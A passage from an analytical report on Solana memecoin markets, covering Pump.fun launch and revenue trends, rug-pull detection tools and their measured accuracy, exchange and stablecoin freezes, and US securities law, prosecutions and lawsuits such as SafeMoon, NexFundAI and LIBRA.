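Traders themselves seem to think that choosing to gamble doesn't mean accepting fraud. According to Lyon, those who boycotted Pump.fun in October 2026, partly over rug pulls, called that month the "worst month ever in the trenches", where "the trenches" is their slang for trading new memecoins.

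### New tokens are not scarce

Pump.fun users launched more than 71,000 tokens on the site's busiest day up to early 2025, but only 26,000 on February 25 of that year, according to *Solana hits 5-month low as memecoin traders back off after $LIBRA scandal* (McGrath, 2025). Zach Pandl, head of research at the crypto asset manager Grayscale, told McGrath that "the current phase of memecoin trading on Solana is over."

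Launches stayed low for the rest of that year but had recovered strongly by September 2026. These daily rates come from seven of Gafarov's ten recordings, each lasting one to three days:

| Recording | Launches per day |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | 11,900 |
| October 2024 | 16,300 |
| February 2025 | 56,800 |
| March 2025 | 25,900 |
| September 2025 | 27,500 |
| December 2025 | 17,500 |
| September 2026 | 41,900 |

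Gafarov's longer record for September 2026 gives a higher rate, about 54,500 launches a day. Launches with incomplete records probably explain the difference, since excluding them from the longer record also gives 41,900. Gafarov chose the recording periods because they were interesting and warns against reading a trend into them, but they show that the supply of new tokens can double or halve within months.

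Buyers have to divide their money among all these launches. In data from Li and colleagues, about 6.3 million Pump.fun tokens attracted an average of 18 buyers each in their first five minutes. That is roughly 115 million buyer entries, so the same wallets must have bought repeatedly. The median token had 12 transactions, far below the mean of 39.

### Did the money per launch fall?

Pump.fun's fee revenue is a rough guide to how much people trade. It set a single-day record of $15.5 million on January 24, 2025, helped by excitement over the Vine Coin token (The Block, *Pump.fun set single-day revenue record, raking in $15.5 million in fees*, 2025). Later that year, daily revenue fell below $300,000 (DL News, *Pump.fun revenue falls to 10-month low amid competition, memecoin slump*). It then recovered to $3.38 million in a day (The Block, *Pump.fun daily revenue tops Hyperliquid as memecoin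 platform stages rebound*).

Despite the slump, the company's revenue rose from $321.3 million in 2024 to $664 million in 2025 (Coinlive, 2026). CryptoPotato's *Pump.fun Leads as Solana App Revenue Hits $2.4B in 2025* reports that revenue across Solana's launchpads doubled in 2025 even though memecoin trading volume fell.

Steady revenue can also hide a loss of customers. Ponyo (2026), in *$PUMP Thesis*, writes that Pump.fun's users halved during the 2025 slump while fees per user doubled. If so, total fees hardly changed, but the site relied on fewer, heavier traders. Ponyo presents this as a strength in an article arguing that PUMP is undervalued. It looks less reassuring for operators, who need slower traders to buy their tokens.

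A second slump followed in 2026. *Are Meme Coins Actually Back?* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that Pump.fun's earnings fell to about $800,000 a day by June, from $4.8 million six months earlier. The earlier figure looks too high, because Syndica's *Deep Dive* (2026) reports $50 million for January 2026, or about $1.6 million a day. That would make the fall about half instead of more than four fifths.

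Revenue per launch fell from at least about $67 in January 2025 to about $33 in June 2026. The January figure is a minimum because it divides that month's fee income of $148.1 million by the number of launches there would have been if every day had matched the record of 71,000. The June figure uses Kamat's count of 24,500 launches a day for the preceding weeks.

Graduations are another test, because each one requires traders to pay in about 85 SOL. The last column below multiplies that amount by the share of tokens that graduated.

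| Period | Launches per day | Share that graduated | SOL paid into graduating tokens, per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 21,900 | 0.66% | 0.56 |
| June 2026 | 24,500 | 0.26% | 0.22 |
| Late September 2026 | 54,500 | 2.2% | 1.8 |

The June rate is from The Block's *Pump.fun activity craters 80% in three months* (2026), and the September 2026 rate assumes that none of the launches with incomplete records graduated. By this measure, money per launch fell by more than half by June, then rose about eightfold in less than four months. The number of launches more than doubled during that rise, so the extra tokens were not simply splitting a fixed amount of money.

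There may be fewer new buyers than the rebound suggests, because traders can sell one token and put the same SOL into the next, and operators can pay for a graduation themselves. Gafarov's record also comes from an unusually good period. *Pump.fun (PUMP) Fell 25% in Two Weeks, Nearly 3 Times Solana's Drop* (Daodu, 2026) reports that the week ending October 4 was Pump.fun's best for revenue since September 2025, and that trading then cooled.

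The boycotting traders called that same October their worst month. A launchpad can make a lot of money in a busy market even when its customers do badly.

### Rug pulls and the price of SOL

Chen and colleagues found that the number of rug pulls on Solana rose and fell with the price of SOL in the first half of 2025. They suggest that operators time their launches for periods when speculation is high. Their evidence is a chart of those six months, and they give no correlation coefficient.

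Operators may benefit from a rising SOL price without having to time their schemes. When SOL rises, its holders feel richer and more people look for the next big gain, so a scheme that would have failed in a quiet month finds buyers. Each SOL an operator takes is also worth more dollars.

Fraud may also affect the price of SOL, which fell 22% in a week in late February 2025. McGrath attributes part of the drop to celebrity memecoin scandals such as LIBRA. A large theft from the exchange Bybit and President Trump's tariff plans had also unsettled the market, so the causes are hard to separate.

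The link seems weaker for launches over a longer period. SOL was worth about $100 to $110 in October 2026, less than its average in any of Gafarov's recordings from 2024 and 2025, yet launches in late September ran at about twice the rate of most of 2025. Rising prices and excitement may matter more than the price level, though this can't be tested with Gafarov's data.

### Where new demand comes from

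Demand can collapse quickly, as it did after January 2025 and again in the first half of 2026. But traders who leave don't necessarily stop speculating. The Block reports that many moved in 2026 to perpetual futures, which are contracts that let people bet on an asset's price, often with borrowed money, without owning it. These traders can easily switch back.

New themes give buyers a reason to return. Chen and colleagues found that "AI", "agent" and "trump" were common words in the names of rug-pull tokens in early 2025, alongside older ones such as "doge" and "pepe". In 1,030 cases, the name closely imitated a well-known token or brand. Operators can copy a new theme within minutes, but judging by the AI-agent boom, its appeal may last only a few months.

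New blockchains can also attract traders. EconoTimes' daily summary *Major Meme Markets Post $118 Million in Nov. 28 Volume, Up 15.5%* (2026) puts Solana at 44.6% of trading, BNB at 23% and Robinhood, a newer competitor, at 21.5%. These are shares of a selected group of markets, which seems to include some tokens that aren't memecoins. The group is also small. It traded $118 million that day, while PumpSwap alone averaged about $557 million a day over the 30 days to mid-August, based on Ishtiaque's figures.

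PumpSwap's volume in those 30 days was $16.7 billion, about 50% more than in April 2025. Ishtiaque's source leaves out very small pools and those with few traders, which removes some wash trading but probably not all of it. The increase is good evidence that money came back to memecoins, but it doesn't show whether that money came from first-time buyers, returning traders or bots.

The pool of buyers therefore looks limited at any given moment, but so far it has refilled after each slump. An operator can't count on that happening soon, because a new theme or a rising market may be months away. Launching more tokens in the meantime is cheap, but other operators can do the same, and they all compete for the traders who remain.

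## Token scanners, early warnings and exchange listing checks

Nobody can investigate tens of thousands of new tokens a day by hand, so traders have to rely on automatic checks to avoid the worst ones. Contract scanners examine a token's code and permissions, while behavioural tools track its holders, trades and liquidity pool. Wallets and trading sites can warn users based on the results, and centralised exchanges can refuse to list a token.

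### Scanning the contract

A contract scanner searches a token's code for powers that its creators could use against buyers. *From Viral to Void* lists three typical checks: whether the creators can still mint tokens, whether they can blacklist wallets, and whether the contract is a proxy whose rules they can replace. A scanner can run these checks before anyone has bought the token.

Sun and colleagues compared 14 detection tools with their list of 34 root causes. Together, the tools covered 25 of the causes, but none covered fake liquidity locks, frozen accounts or wash trading. In a trial on 30 real cases, one tool had a hit rate of 100%, but it supported only 4 of the 15 single-cause cases. Counting the other 11 as misses would cut its hit rate on the 15 cases to 27%.

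*RPHunter* reports a larger test, with 645 rug pulls and 1,675 sound tokens from Ethereum and similar blockchains.

| Tool | What it examines | Rug pulls caught | Sound tokens wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pied-Piper | Code | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| CRPWarner | Code | 56.2% | 47.3% |
| GoPlus, a commercial scanner | – | 78.2% | 10.6% |
| RPHunter | Code and transactions | 93.8% | 1.8% |

More than a third of the rug pulls (229) had no obviously dangerous code. Their creators mostly withdrew liquidity they had never locked, so tools that check only code had little to detect. CRPWarner flagged sound tokens almost as often as rug pulls, which makes its warnings nearly useless on this sample.

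RPHunter's developers ran the comparison themselves and trained their tool on tokens from the same collection. They also left out 131 rug pulls whose makers hadn't published the source code. When they tried the tool on 9,528 new Ethereum tokens from May 2024, it flagged 4,801. They checked 247 of the flagged tokens by hand and found 23 false alarms. That is a good result, but checking only flagged tokens can't show how many rug pulls the tool missed.

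A tool's measured accuracy can vary widely from test to test. *LROO Rug Pull Detector* (2026) puts CRPWarner's accuracy at 20%, whereas RPHunter's figures imply about 54%. Both papers were presenting competing tools, and the 2026 paper reports 98% accuracy for its own.

A contract scanner can check little on an ordinary Solana token beyond the mint and freeze authorities. In tests, a version of RPHunter that used only transactions caught 81% of rug pulls and wrongly flagged 13% of sound tokens. These results give a rough idea of what a tool can do without custom code to read, although none of the test tokens were on Solana.

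### What a pass tells the buyer

The value of a pass depends on how many bad tokens there were to begin with. Suppose a scanner performs as GoPlus did in that test, so that it passes 21.8% of bad tokens and 89.4% of sound ones. Then

odds that a passed token is bad = odds before the scan × 0.218/0.894

A pass therefore cuts the odds to about a quarter of what they were. These are the results for 1,000 launches:

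| Share of launches that are bad | Bad tokens that pass | Sound tokens that pass | Chance that a passed token is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 61 | 645 | 9% |
| 50% | 109 | 447 | 20% |
| 76% | 166 | 215 | 44% |
| 98% | 214 | 18 | 92% |

The first row matches the mix of tokens in the test. The third uses the share of Solana tokens that Chen and colleagues labelled as rug pulls, and the last uses a share close to Solidus Labs' figure for Pump.fun. The table is only an illustration, because those labels include tokens that simply failed and GoPlus might perform differently on Solana. But a scanner that does well in a test can still leave a buyer with close to even odds of a bad token in a real market.

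A warning is much more reliable in such a market. In the third row, the scanner would flag 594 bad tokens and 25 sound ones, so 96% of its warnings would be right.

Hu and colleagues got a similar result with real Solana data. They trained several models to predict which Pump.fun tokens would be high-risk after graduation. They first removed tokens that had sold out in under a minute or had fewer than 100 holders, since 95% of those were high-risk. Of the rest, 74% were high-risk. When their best single model classed a token as normal, it was right about 55% of the time.

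### Following holders, trades and pools

Behavioural tools can catch schemes that use ordinary transactions. They may check how much of a token the largest holders own, whether one address funded several of them, and whether someone is removing money from the pool. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Meme Token Market Transparency*, propose linking addresses that belong to the same owner before judging a memecoin's liquidity risk. Three of the researchers worked in Binance's risk department, but that doesn't show that the exchange uses the method to choose which tokens to list.

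Warning signs aren't consistent across samples, so a rule that works in one setting may fail in another. *Early Rug Pull Detection on Solana* (Heydaridoost, Kashani and colleagues, 2026) found that after 12.5 minutes, rug pulls had involved a median of 145 addresses, compared with 58.5 for other tokens. Hu and colleagues, however, found that high-risk tokens had fewer holders at graduation. Both findings can be right, because the studies define bad tokens differently and measure them at different stages, but a buyer can't treat a large number of wallets as a sign of safety.

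The data can also be incomplete when a buyer needs it. At 12.5 minutes, Heydaridoost and colleagues had no usable liquidity figure for 58% of their tokens and had recovered transfers for fewer than half. Chen and colleagues found that four popular token-data sites often gave different prices for the same token at the same moment.

Information from outside the blockchain adds little. Among the tokens that Chen and colleagues labelled as rug pulls, only 19% listed an X account and 14% listed a website. Fewer than a third of those websites were real and working. Chen and colleagues don't say how many honest new tokens have a website, so it is unclear whether a missing one is a useful warning.

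### Predicting the first hour

Li and colleagues tested early prediction on by far the largest sample, 6.3 million tokens from Pump.fun and about 98,000 from Raydium that appeared between the end of November 2024 and June 2025. Their models used the first five minutes of trading to predict whether each token would count as a rug pull at one hour.

A token met the definition if the value of its pool fell by 99% or if it spent more than 80% of its life without trading. Li and colleagues removed tokens that met it within the first five minutes. On Pump.fun, inactivity was the more useful of the two signs, so the models were partly predicting which tokens people would stop trading. The average Pump.fun token's last trade in the first five minutes came after 162 seconds. Many tokens had therefore probably stopped trading before the prediction began, which made their later inactivity easy to predict.

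The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient for the two strongest types of model. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means predictions unrelated to what happened, and a negative score means predictions that tended to be wrong.

| Trained on | Tested on | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump.fun | Pump.fun | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Raydium | Raydium | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Raydium | Pump.fun | −0.04 | 0.00 |
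| Pump.fun | Raydium | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| Both | Pump.fun | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Both | Raydium | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The models had modest success on the platform they were trained on and none on the other. Trading on the two platforms is very different. In the first five minutes, the median Pump.fun token had 12 transactions, compared with 385 for the median Raydium token.

Combining data from both platforms improved detection slightly on Pump.fun, but on Raydium the combined models did worse than those trained on Raydium alone. Li and colleagues nonetheless conclude that combining the data makes detection more reliable.

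The paper's results look stronger by F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of rug pulls caught. XGBoost scored 0.78 on Pump.fun, only slightly above the 0.76 a program would get by flagging every token, since about 61% of the Pump.fun tokens in the test data were rug pulls. Li and colleagues say the models aren't ready for real use because missed rug pulls would be costly for investors.

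### Is the warning early enough?

In a quarter of the rug pulls that Chen and colleagues labelled, the operators first took profits within 12.5 minutes, in half within 35.5 minutes and in three quarters within 93 minutes. Heydaridoost and colleagues used these three times as deadlines for predictions. They counted a token as a rug pull only if its liquidity fell by more than 80%, its price fell by more than 90% and the liquidity stayed low for most of the next half hour, all within about a day of launch.

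They scored the models by average precision, which is higher when a model ranks rug pulls above other tokens. Among the 136 test tokens that they could follow through all three periods, a random ordering would score about 0.28. XGBoost scored 0.46 at 12.5 minutes, 0.45 at 35.5 minutes and 0.39 at 93 minutes, so waiting longer didn't clearly help. More complex models that also used the network of transfers between addresses had no statistically reliable advantage. But the sample was small and left out the fastest rug pulls.

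The models did much worse on newer tokens. Average precision was between 0.82 and 0.91 on the tokens used to choose the models' settings, but between 0.45 and 0.63 on the later tokens used for the final test. Pump.fun tokens made up about an eighth of the training data but about two thirds of the test data. Developers would therefore have to keep retraining a scanner as the market changed, and a good score from last year is weak evidence that it works on today's tokens.

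RPHunter took about 21 seconds to analyze a token, while GoPlus could take more than five minutes on a newly created one, by which time Li and colleagues' models would already have made their prediction. The F1 score of RPHunter's transaction-only version rose from 0.65 after 100 transactions to 0.76 after 500, but most Pump.fun tokens have far fewer than 100 transactions in their first five minutes.

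According to Li and colleagues, another team used signs of wash trading to give an average of 3.8 hours' warning on BNB Smart Chain. Most of the labelled Solana schemes were too short to allow that much warning.

Even a warning issued five minutes after launch comes too late for the first buyers. In the creator-funded sniping that Pine Analytics studied, the sniping wallets had usually sold by then. The warning can still protect people who haven't bought yet, but holders can only try to sell before everyone else does.

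### How much money a warning could save

Hu and colleagues tested their risk scores by simulating a buyer who purchased 100 tokens at the graduation price and sold them at random times over the next hour. The buyer lost 60.7% of the money when choosing tokens without a model and 26.6% when choosing the 100 with the safest scores, a 56% smaller loss. For 200 tokens, using the scores reduced the loss from 64.8% to 31.5%.

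The model helped, since 80 of the 100 tokens it chose were not high-risk, compared with about 25 without it. But the buyer still lost more than a quarter of the money in an average of half an hour, and even that result required rejecting more than 98% of the roughly 6,500 tokens in the test.

Real buyers might do worse than the simulated ones, because Hu and colleagues assumed that buyers could always get the graduation price and don't mention subtracting fees. They also divided old and new tokens at random between training and testing, so the model could learn from tokens launched after those it was tested on. In Heydaridoost and colleagues' study, splitting the data this way raised a different accuracy score by 0.07 to 0.17, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

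### Warnings on the trading screen

A wallet or trading site can show a scanner's result just before someone buys, which is more useful than a report the buyer has to look for. But if the scan hasn't finished, or the tool doesn't cover that type of fraud, the buyer may see no warning, just as they would for a sound token. Heydaridoost and colleagues recommend using early scores to decide which tokens people should review first, rather than as final verdicts.

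Many wallets and exchanges can also mislead users by displaying a token's short symbol more prominently than its name. Chen and colleagues found 3,203 rug-pull tokens with a symbol that resembled a well-known asset or idea but had no clear connection to the token's name. One called "Official Useless Coin" used ETH, the symbol for ether. A wallet could catch many of these tokens by checking their addresses against a list of genuine tokens' addresses.

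### What centralised exchanges can do

Listing reviews by centralised exchanges can limit the damage from a manipulated token by keeping it away from the exchanges' customers, a much larger group than the people who trade new tokens on Pump.fun or Raydium. The reviews don't protect those traders.

A listing doesn't mean the exchange considers the price reasonable. Binance opened trading in TRUMP on January 19, 2025, within two days of its launch, although the issuers held 80% of the supply. Binance gave the token a label for risky new projects and required customers to pass a quiz before trading it. The price peaked that day, so customers who passed the quiz and bought then could still have lost most of their money.

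Exchanges also monitor trading after they list a token, especially trading by market makers, which continually offer to buy and sell a token so that other people can trade it. In March 2025 Binance removed a market maker for MOVE, the token of a blockchain project. According to Binance, the firm had sold about 66 million MOVE the day after the listing in December, while placing few buy orders, and made a $38 million profit. Binance froze the proceeds to compensate users.

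Binance acted more than three months after the sales, so its surveillance didn't protect the people who bought that day. But Binance could seize the money because the firm kept it in a Binance account.

Earlier that month, Binance had removed a market maker for two other tokens. One of them was GPS, issued by GoPlus, the company behind the scanner. Binance acted against the market maker, not GoPlus, but the case shows that a security company's token can have the same trading problems as any other.

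Outsiders can't calculate a hit rate for listing reviews as they can for scanners, because exchanges publish little about the tokens they turn down.

### Cashing out and freezing the money

An operator who has drained a pool usually holds SOL or another cryptocurrency, and may need a centralised exchange to turn it into dollars. Exchanges generally check customers' identities, so investigators who trace the money to an exchange can ask whose account received it. Tracing helps most when many schemes pay into one address, as in the star-shaped groups that Chen and colleagues found. The money is harder to trace if the operator has moved it to another blockchain or used a mixer, which pools people's funds to obscure their origin.

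Identity checks also depend on someone reporting the theft and identifying the right addresses. For a typical scheme that takes about $1,000 from a few strangers, it's hard to see who would pay for that work.

Companies that issue stablecoins can freeze them wherever they are on the ledger. In late May 2025, after a New York court order, USDC issuer Circle froze about $58 million in two wallets linked to LIBRA, equal to more than half of the $107 million that Lookonchain had traced to the team. The court had time to act because the money was still in the wallets more than three months after the launch. A judge lifted the freeze in August.

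Most operators don't leave that much money in a form that an issuer can freeze. The addresses that Chen and colleagues traced received most of their gains in SOL, which has no issuer. An exchange can freeze SOL only after someone deposits it there.

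## Securities law, prosecutions and lawsuits

Freezing a wallet is temporary. A court can take an operator's money permanently, or send the operator to prison, only after finding that someone broke a law. In the United States, which laws apply depends partly on whether the token was a security, the legal category that includes shares and bonds. Anyone who sells a security to the public must register the sale with the SEC or qualify for an exemption.

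### What makes something an investment contract

A memecoin isn't a share or a bond, so it can be a security only if someone sells it as part of an "investment contract". The US Supreme Court defined that term in a 1946 case about the Howey company, which had sold plots in a Florida citrus grove along with contracts to manage the land and give the buyers a share of the profits. The court ruled that this was an investment contract because the buyers, who weren't farmers, were paying for a return on someone else's work.

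Under the Howey test, a deal is an investment contract if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. Those efforts must be the managerial ones that determine whether the enterprise succeeds.

Someone who spends 10 SOL on a memecoin is putting in money and probably hopes for a profit. But the SOL goes into a pool or onto a curve, where nobody uses it to build anything, and any profit comes from later buyers. If the founder had promised to spend the money on a game that required the token, the buyer would be relying on the founder's work, much like the buyers of the orange groves.

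Promotion is harder to classify. A memecoin's price depends heavily on whether its makers can attract a crowd, so promotion looks a lot like an effort that decides the coin's success or failure. But the SEC's *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, issued on February 27, 2025, says buyers probably can't reasonably expect profits from promoters' efforts if the promoters mainly hype the coin online and get it listed on trading platforms.

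### The staff statement and the dissent

The staff compared memecoins to collectibles and concluded that typical ones are not securities. In their view, makers therefore don't have to register sales, and federal securities law doesn't protect buyers or holders. The staff made an exception for products labeled memecoins to evade the law. Cooley (2025) also points to a footnote in the statement saying that whether a particular coin is a security depends on its facts.

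Hester Peirce, the commissioner who led the SEC's crypto task force, said the statement was issued because the agency had a lot of other work and wanted the question off its agenda, according to Axios' *Why the SEC staff ruled out actions on meme coins* (2025).

Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025) conclude in *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities* that most memecoins now fall outside the SEC's fraud enforcement, and that it is unclear who will oversee them. Buyers of those coins also lose a claim that buyers of unregistered securities have, which is to sue the seller for their money back without proving that anyone lied.

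The SEC's rules on paid promotion stop applying too. Kim Kardashian settled with the SEC over her EMAX post because the agency treated that token as a security, and paid promoters of securities must disclose how much they received. A celebrity paid $250,000 to promote a typical memecoin today would still be expected to disclose the payment under consumer protection rules, but not the amount.

Caroline Crenshaw, then the only Democrat on the SEC, published a rebuttal the same day, according to Freewritings' *SEC Staff Statement on Meme Coins and Commissioner Crenshaw’s Response* (2025). She objected that the staff had used a vague definition to exempt a whole class of products from the agency's oversight, even though the Howey test is applied to each deal individually.

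Her objection is strongest for tokens that came with a plan. The makers of the *Squid Game* token promised a game, and those of Save the Kids promised donations to charity, yet people could easily have called either token a memecoin. The staff's reading seems reasonable for a token that offers only an image, such as a picture of a dog.

### What the SEC and Congress did in 2026

The staff statement had no legal force, but the commissioners adopted much the same position in March 2026. Their interpretation replaces the staff's views and classes memecoins as "digital collectibles", with the Solana memecoin dogwifhat as an example. Dogecoin falls under "digital commodities" instead because it is the working currency of its own blockchain.

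The SEC also says a collectible could become part of an investment contract only if the token's issuer, or someone acting for the issuer, promises important managerial work before or during the sale. The promise is more likely to count if it includes milestones, a timeline, staff and funding. Vague promises probably don't count, and neither do promises by fans who have no connection with the issuer.

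A creator who publishes a detailed business plan therefore takes on far more legal duties than one who presents a coin as a joke. That makes some sense, because buyers may rely on the plan, but it also gives operators a reason to promise as little as possible. A court could reasonably rule either way on LIBRA under this approach, because Milei's post described a project to fund small businesses but gave few details.

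The interpretation is the SEC's official position, but Sidley's *SEC Releases Landmark Interpretation on Application of U.S. Securities Laws* notes that it doesn't bind federal courts. A judge can still decide that a particular memecoin was a security, and buyers can still sue on that basis.

Congress could have written clearer rules into law with the Clarity Act, a bill of more than 600 pages. It would have divided crypto oversight between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), giving the CFTC the larger share. According to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), critics thought the industry preferred the CFTC because it is a much smaller regulator. Industry executives denied this.

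The House passed a version of the Clarity Act in 2025, but on September 15, 2026 the Senate voted 49–50 on taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that a handful of Republicans joined the Democrats in opposing it. The bill is still on the Senate's calendar, according to CryptoDesk's *CLARITY Act Dies 49-50 in the Senate* (2026). Unless the bill becomes law, a future SEC could reverse the current position on memecoins without asking Congress.

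### The laws that remain

Wire fraud is the most useful criminal charge. It covers schemes to get money by deception using electronic communications, carries up to 20 years in prison, and applies whether or not a token is a security. In an April 2025 memo, the Justice Department told prosecutors to avoid charges that required proving a token's legal category if another charge, such as wire fraud, was available. The department also disbanded its crypto enforcement team, but the memo listed rug pulls by fake development projects among the frauds it still wanted to prosecute.

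The CFTC can sue over fraud and manipulation in commodities, and the 2026 interpretation says that tokens that aren't securities could be commodities. But the CFTC doesn't supervise ordinary trading in these tokens the way the SEC supervises stock markets, so it usually gets involved only after fraud or manipulation has occurred.

Federal prosecutors and the CFTC had already used commodities law against pump-and-dumps. In March 2021 they accused the antivirus entrepreneur John McAfee of buying small coins with his team, recommending them on Twitter while hiding that they planned to sell, and making more than $2 million. McAfee died in a Spanish prison that June, before trial.

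The Federal Trade Commission and the states can enforce consumer protection law, which covers deceptive sales of almost anything, including collectibles. State prosecutors can also use their own fraud laws. New York's Martin Act, which covers both securities and commodities, is unusually powerful because the state's attorney general can win a civil case under it without proving that the seller intended to deceive.

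### Lying and saying nothing

All these laws work best when someone lied. A founder who promises a locked pool and then empties it has made a false statement that buyers relied on. The case is harder if an anonymous creator launches a coin, says nothing about their plans and sells their tokens an hour later. Sellers generally don't have to announce a sale in advance, and buyers knew the coin had no product.

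| What the operator did | What a prosecutor could call deception |
|---|---|
| Promised a product and took the money | The promise, if the operator never meant to keep it |
| Sold a honeypot | Hiding a sales ban in what looked like a tradable token |
| Bought through many wallets and traded with themselves | The false impression of many owners and strong demand |
| Openly held a large share and sold it | Possibly nothing |

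The third row describes many Pump.fun schemes. Faked trading can be fraud even if the operator writes nothing, but prosecutors have to prove that one person or team controlled the wallets and that the trades were meant to mislead people. In the fourth row, the operator may have treated buyers badly without committing a crime. TRUMP's issuers, for example, disclosed their 80% share before anyone bought.

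A fraud prosecution can fail if prosecutors can't prove a false statement. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of the token of Mango Markets, a crypto exchange, then borrowed about $110 million in crypto against his inflated holdings. A jury convicted him of fraud and manipulation in 2024. In May 2025 the judge acquitted him of wire fraud because prosecutors had not shown that he made any false statement to the exchange, a program that lent automatically to anyone who met its conditions. The judge also threw out the commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district.

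Eisenberg took money from a lending program, whereas a memecoin operator usually takes it from people, so his case is a weak defence for someone who fooled human buyers. It might matter more if the buyers were sniper bots that buy nearly every new token regardless of what its creator said.

### SafeMoon and its "locked" pool

The leading US conviction for a rug pull came in the SafeMoon case, though the theft took months rather than minutes. The token launched in March 2021 with a 10% tax on every transaction. Half of the tax was supposed to go to existing holders and half to the trading pool. SafeMoon's managers said that the pool was locked and that insiders therefore couldn't drain it.

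According to the IRS's *CEO of digital asset company SafeMoon sentenced to 100 months in prison* (2026), chief executive Braden John Karony and his partners had kept access to SafeMoon's liquidity pool and took millions of dollars' worth of tokens from it. They also said they weren't trading SafeMoon, but sometimes sold it at its highest prices. Karony acquired more than $9 million in crypto and spent some of it on a $2.2 million house and two Audi R8 sports cars.

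In May 2021, soon after SafeMoon launched, CertiK publicly warned that its owners controlled tokens paid for by the fee. Millions of people held the token anyway, and its market value passed $8 billion, nearly a thousand times what Karony took.

Prosecutors charged Karony and two others in late 2023. A jury convicted him in May 2025 of conspiring to commit securities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and a judge sentenced him to 100 months in prison in February 2026. Thomas Smith, the former technology chief, had pleaded guilty. The third defendant, Kyle Nagy, fled to Russia, where he reportedly told police that two security service officers had extorted $4.5 million from him.

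The judge ordered Karony to forfeit about $7.5 million, and the jury decided he should lose two homes. The amount of restitution was still undecided at sentencing. One federal official put the number of victims at over a million, so even if the government collected all $7.5 million and gave it to them, they would get less than $7.50 each on average.

### The early NFT cases

Some of the first rug pull prosecutions involved NFTs, tokens that each represent a unique item, usually a picture. In January 2022 Ethan Nguyen and Andre Llacuna sold a collection of cartoon characters called Frosties for about $1.1 million. They had promised buyers prizes and early access to a game, but closed the project within hours of selling out. Federal agents arrested them that March as they prepared to sell another collection. Prosecutors charged both with conspiring to commit wire fraud and money laundering.

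Aurélien Michel, the French developer of the Mutant Ape Planet collection, took about $2.9 million from buyers in a similar way. He told them in an online chat that he hadn't intended to rug them but that the community had become "too toxic". Agents arrested him at a New York airport in January 2023, and he pleaded guilty that November to conspiring to commit wire fraud. He agreed to forfeit $1.4 million.

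In both cases, the developers promised specific benefits and took the money without providing them. That is ordinary fraud, so neither case required a court to decide whether an ape NFT was a security.

### The FBI's own token

Proving a pump-and-dump usually requires evidence of what the traders intended. In 2024 the FBI gathered this evidence by creating a company and an Ethereum token called NexFundAI, then looking for market makers willing to fake trading in it. Schwartz (2024) reports in *The FBI created its own crypto token called ‘NexFundAI’* that a judge unsealed charges against 18 people and companies that October.

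Prosecutors charged three market makers, ZM Quant, CLS Global and MyTrade, over wash trading of the FBI's token. They charged a fourth, Gotbit, over other clients' tokens. The IRS quotes one defendant telling a prospective client that the aim was to find buyers who were "people you don't know about or don't care about". The defendant added that these buyers had to lose money for the market maker and its client to profit.

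That is unusually direct evidence, which trading data could not have supplied. The government also seized more than $25 million in crypto, and the SEC brought parallel civil charges against three of the companies and nine people, according to ForkLog.

The first convictions came quickly, but the sentences were light:

| Defendant | Outcome in 2025 | Money |
|---|---|---|
| CLS Global | Guilty plea, three years' probation and a ban on serving US customers | About $428,000 |
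| Gotbit | Guilty plea and five years' probation | About $23 million forfeited, together with its founder |
| Aleksei Andriunin, Gotbit's founder | Guilty plea and eight months in prison | Included in Gotbit's forfeiture |

Gotbit is a rare case in which the government recovered a large sum. Its founder still had a business and a large amount of crypto that the government could take, unlike an operator who makes a few thousand dollars per token and moves on.

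### Wallet records in court

On-chain records help prosecutors because nobody can delete or quietly alter them. In the SafeMoon case, investigators followed the money through private wallets, complicated transactions and exchange accounts under false names. But prosecutors usually need an exchange's customer records, a seized device, a message or a witness to link an address to a person.

Defendants can also challenge the methods used to link wallets. In the trial of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the bitcoin mixer Bitcoin Fog, the defence argued that nobody had properly measured the error rate of Chainalysis's tracing software. A federal judge allowed the tracing evidence in February 2024, and a jury convicted Sterlingov the following month. The ruling helps prosecutors, but it concerned bitcoin. Some of the methods for linking Solana wallets are different, and prosecutors would have to defend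 them separately.

The FBI's token, NexFundAI, shows how tracing can mislead. According to ForkLog, Lookonchain found that a wallet that made more than $11 million by manipulating the Saitama token had once sent 0.01 ether to the address that created NexFundAI. An analyst who relied only on shared funding might have concluded that one group was behind both tokens, and that the FBI had been manipulating Saitama. But the payment may have come from someone already helping the investigation.

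### Suing over Pump.fun, HAWK and LIBRA

Buyers can sue without waiting for a prosecutor. In January 2025, traders in New York began suing the company behind Pump.fun, arguing that its tokens were unregistered securities and that it shared responsibility for selling them. Holding the company liable would avoid having to find thousands of anonymous creators.

The SEC staff's statement, issued a few weeks later, made that argument harder to sustain. In July 2025 the plaintiffs added racketeering claims that accused Pump.fun of running something like a rigged casino, and they named companies connected with Solana as defendants. In December 2025 the judge let them expand the complaint with material from about 5,000 internal messages obtained from an informant. The messages could matter if they show what the company knew about insiders, but the claims remain allegations.

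A ruling about another platform suggests that lawsuits based on the securities theory are hard to win. On July 30, 2026, a judge dismissed much of a suit by customers who said the exchange Coinbase had illegally sold them securities, Stempel (2026) reports in *Coinbase beats much of customer lawsuit over US token sales*. Pump.fun's position is somewhat different because its own program creates the tokens and sets their opening price.

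HAWK's buyers also claimed that they had bought an unregistered security, in a complaint filed two months before the staff statement. The statement doesn't bind a judge, but the buyers would have to show that the people behind HAWK offered more than a famous name and publicity.

The LIBRA class action in New York alleged deception rather than violations of registration rules. The case was dismissed, and almost two years after the launch, LIBRA's buyers have seen no criminal conviction and won no civil judgment.

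### Bans on officials' tokens

Fraud law is a poor tool against a politician who discloses the terms of a token and then profits from it. According to a document published by the Senate Banking Committee, TRUMP and MELANIA reportedly attracted many first-time crypto investors. Those buyers may have lost money without being lied to.

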